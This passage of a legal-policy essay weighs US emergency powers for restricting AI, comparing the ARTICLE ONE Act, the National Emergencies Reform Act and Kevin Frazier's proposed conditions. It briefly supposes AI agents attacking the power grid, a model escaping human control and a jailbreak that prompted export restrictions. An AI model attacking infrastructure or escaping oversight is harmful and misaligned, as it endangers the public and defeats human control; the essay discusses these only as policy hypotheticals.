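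Supporters can also argue that a president needs powers that already exist, because nobody writes a good statute during a crisis. Congress has no general law on AI safety, and in September 2026 the House left for its election recess five days after Amodei's warning. Opponents can reply that existing powers don't fit AI well, so a president in a hurry has to stretch them. The Energy Department stretched a power meant for storms to cover years of growth in demand, and lost. Congress could avoid this by writing an AI emergency statute in advance, but that would require agreement it has not yet reached.

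### Arguments against it

An emergency order may not survive in court. IEEPA probably doesn't let a president halt purely domestic training, so an administration that relied on it could lose the case in the middle of a crisis. A president could choose legally safer measures, such as a ban on chip imports or foreign sales. Even an unlawful order can stay in force for months during a lawsuit, as Trump's tariffs did, and a few months might matter a great deal if a dangerous model were about to finish training. But a president who relied on that delay would knowingly be giving an order that is probably illegal, and a laboratory's lawyers would ask a judge to suspend it immediately.

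Critics also worry that a president would use the power selectively, to punish one company or favor its competitors. Anthropic's treatment in June 2026 makes this fear reasonable. But the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic without an emergency declaration, so giving up emergency powers would not remove the danger. An IEEPA order is at least public, and the president could write it as a general rule with a computing threshold. Officials could still be selective in deciding which companies get licenses to exceed the threshold.

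The third worry is that restrictions outlast the reason for them. Canaparo and Larkin describe Trump's border emergency and the emergency Biden used to cancel student debt as arguably pretexts. They argue that each president had long known about the problem and acted after failing to persuade Congress. An AI emergency declared after years of warnings and stalled bills would look much the same.

Restrictions on dangerous AI may need to last longer than those imposed for a hurricane, because anyone can copy a model's weights indefinitely once they are public. But Congress can set long-lasting rules by statute rather than leaving them to an emergency declaration, as it eventually did for Chinese investment and export controls.

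### Emergencies that end unless Congress approves them

The most common proposal would reverse the burden by ending an emergency after a short period unless Congress votes to keep it. This is close to what the NEA's drafters first wanted. The leading bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), which Republican Chip Roy of Texas and Democrat Steve Cohen of Tennessee reintroduced in August 2026.

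Under the bill, an emergency lapses after 30 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. Congress must also approve the powers the president wants to use, and can approve some and reject others. If Congress doesn't approve the emergency, the president can't declare another over the same circumstances during that term. An approved emergency lasts a year unless Congress votes to renew it.

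With this change, opponents could end the emergency with a majority vote against approval in either chamber, instead of needing two-thirds of both. *Chadha* would not be an obstacle, because the approval would be an ordinary law that the president would want to sign.

Cohen also introduced the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*, which has a different clock and an absolute limit.

| | ARTICLE ONE Act | National Emergencies Reform Act |
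|---|---|---|
| Time for Congress to approve | 30 calendar days | 20 days on which the chambers sit |
| Renewal | Congress votes every year | Congress votes every year, up to five years in total |
| Use of powers | Only those Congress approves | Only those Congress approves, and only to address that emergency |
| Emergencies resting on IEEPA alone | Present rules continue | Present rules continue |
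| Status in early December 2026 | Reintroduced in August 2026 | In committee since June 2025 |

Neither has become law, though the idea has support in both parties. A Senate committee approved an early version of the ARTICLE ONE Act 11–2 in 2019, according to Dayton, and a House committee approved another in September 2024 (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). A Senate committee also approved a similar bill, the REPUBLIC Act, in 2024 (Office of Sen. Rand Paul, *HSGAC Passes Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan REPUBLIC Act*). That bill is now part of a larger one in the U.S. House of Representatives. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

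Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, the energy emergency would have expired automatically on February 19, 2025 unless Congress had voted to approve it. Congress probably would have, since Republicans controlled both chambers and the Senate refused a week later to end the emergency. The bill would matter more at the yearly renewal. Under present law, Trump can extend the emergency by notice in January 2027, but under the bill the new Democratic majorities could end it by not voting to renew it.

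### Why the bills leave out sanctions

Neither bill would help Congress end the hypothetical ban on foreign sales, because that ban rests on IEEPA. Senators took IEEPA emergencies out of the ARTICLE ONE Act in 2019, and Dayton says they did so mainly because so many sanctions depend on those emergencies. The Niskanen Center, the think tank that published Dayton's testimony, says IEEPA raises "unique considerations" that Congress should address in separate legislation.

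The concern is reasonable, because Congress would otherwise have to vote every year on dozens of sanctions programs, most of which it supports, and a missed deadline could release money belonging to terrorists or hackers. But the exemption is wide. Presidents used IEEPA for the measures on foreign cloud customers, Chinese investment and foreign technology, and Trump used it for his tariffs. The exemption also seems to cover the Iran emergency of 1979, although Cohen complains in his press release that a Carter-era emergency is still in force.

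A president who wanted to restrict AI could keep the exemption by citing no emergency power other than IEEPA. If he also invoked the Communications Act, for instance, the whole emergency would come under the 30-day rule. The bill would therefore matter mainly for orders that IEEPA can't support, such as one to take over data centers.

Congress could instead base the approval requirement on what an order does. It could keep the present rules for orders that freeze the property of named foreign governments, companies or people, and require approval for orders that use IEEPA to regulate what American businesses make, sell or buy. The ban on foreign sales would then lapse on March 31 unless both chambers approved it, while sanctions on foreign hackers continued. Drafting this would take some care, because the hacking emergency of 2015 has supported both kinds of measure. Congress would also have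 to vote on popular programs, such as the ban on Chinese software in cars, and would probably approve them.

None of this would help a Congress that wants restrictions the president refuses to impose, because a deadline can only end an existing emergency.

### When inaction ends a needed restriction

The main objection to automatic expiry is that a necessary restriction could end without Congress ever deciding to end it. Suppose a president had declared an emergency on September 18, 2026, after AI agents attacked the power grid, and had closed the foreign accounts the attackers used. Under a 30-day rule that covered IEEPA, the order would have lapsed on October 18, when the House was in recess until after the November 3 election.

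The ARTICLE ONE Act pauses the deadline for Congress to approve an emergency only if Congress is physically unable to meet, so the deadline would keep running while members were away campaigning. Party leaders could call members back, but the bill requires the leaders of both parties in both chambers to agree. The president could use his own constitutional power to convene Congress, but he couldn't make it vote. If Congress did not approve the emergency, he could not declare it again over the same attack, though he could declare one over a new attack.

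The bill would reduce the risk. A committee that failed to act on an approval resolution within ten days would lose control of it, and opponents in the Senate could not prevent a vote by prolonging debate. The House could still change its rules to avoid voting, as it did on the tariffs. But under the bill, the lack of a vote would end the emergency instead of keeping it in force, so a president's allies would have a strong reason to hold one.

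Counting only the days when Congress sits, as in Cohen's other bill, solves the recess problem, but the September emergency could then have run well into December before Congress had to decide. A friendly House majority might stretch the period further, because a legislative day technically lasts until the House adjourns. A bad restriction could therefore stay in place for months, though a calendar deadline could let a good one lapse.

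A president whose order lapsed could still restrict exports of models or chips under ECRA, which doesn't require an emergency declaration. Congress could also write an exception for AI that lets an order last longer when an independent body certifies that an attack is continuing.

### Frazier's conditions for AI emergencies

Kevin Frazier proposes something similar for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He writes mainly about state governors, whose emergency laws often cover any "man-made" disaster and let them suspend regulations or take private property. He fears that alarm about AI will make officials use such powers before an emergency has happened. His four conditions, if the limits on duration and scope count separately, are:

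- **An objective trigger.** The official must have verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own warning would not be enough.
- **Approval by the legislature.** A declaration lapses within a short period, such as 14 days, unless legislators ratify it.
- **A fixed duration.** Each renewal needs a new vote and new evidence.
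- **A limited scope.** The law says which powers apply to AI incidents and leaves out the most sweeping ones.

Frazier wants legislatures to act early because, during COVID-19, states limited emergency powers only after governors had used them and the issue had become partisan. Michigan's supreme court struck down a law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days. Some legal scholars think the states overcorrected and left governors less able to respond to the next disaster.

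The objective trigger would require presidents who restrict AI against the wishes of Congress to have evidence checked by someone other than their own staff. The federal bills lack this requirement. If such a rule had also covered export controls, the Commerce Department would have had to show why Fable's jailbreak was dangerous before it restricted Anthropic's models.

If a model escapes human control, the trigger may come too late to prevent the worst of the harm, because an independent body must first verify the incident. A trigger based on test results would work better in this case than one that waits for damage, but experts disagree more about what test results mean than about whether damage such as a power outage has occurred.

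Frazier's fourteen-day deadline is also very short for Congress. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act's timetable, a committee could hold an approval resolution for ten days, and the House could not take it up until the third legislative day after that. Congress would need faster procedures to meet the deadline.

The limit on scope would be easiest to adapt. Congress could, for example, allow a president to close foreign accounts or pause the release of a specific model, but not to seize a company. Such a law would also give the president clearer authority for the permitted measures than IEEPA does.

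Frazier's conditions limit when an official may declare an emergency but never require a declaration, so they would change little if the president refused to act. Congress could go further and pass a law that automatically pauses a model's release after an independent finding, without a presidential declaration. The president would have to sign that law, or Congress would have to override his veto.

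A president has little reason to sign any of these reforms, because they would limit his own powers. Congress could make signing easier by delaying the start of a new law until after the next inauguration, in January 2029. Trump would then give up none of his own powers, and neither party could be sure whose president the law would limit.
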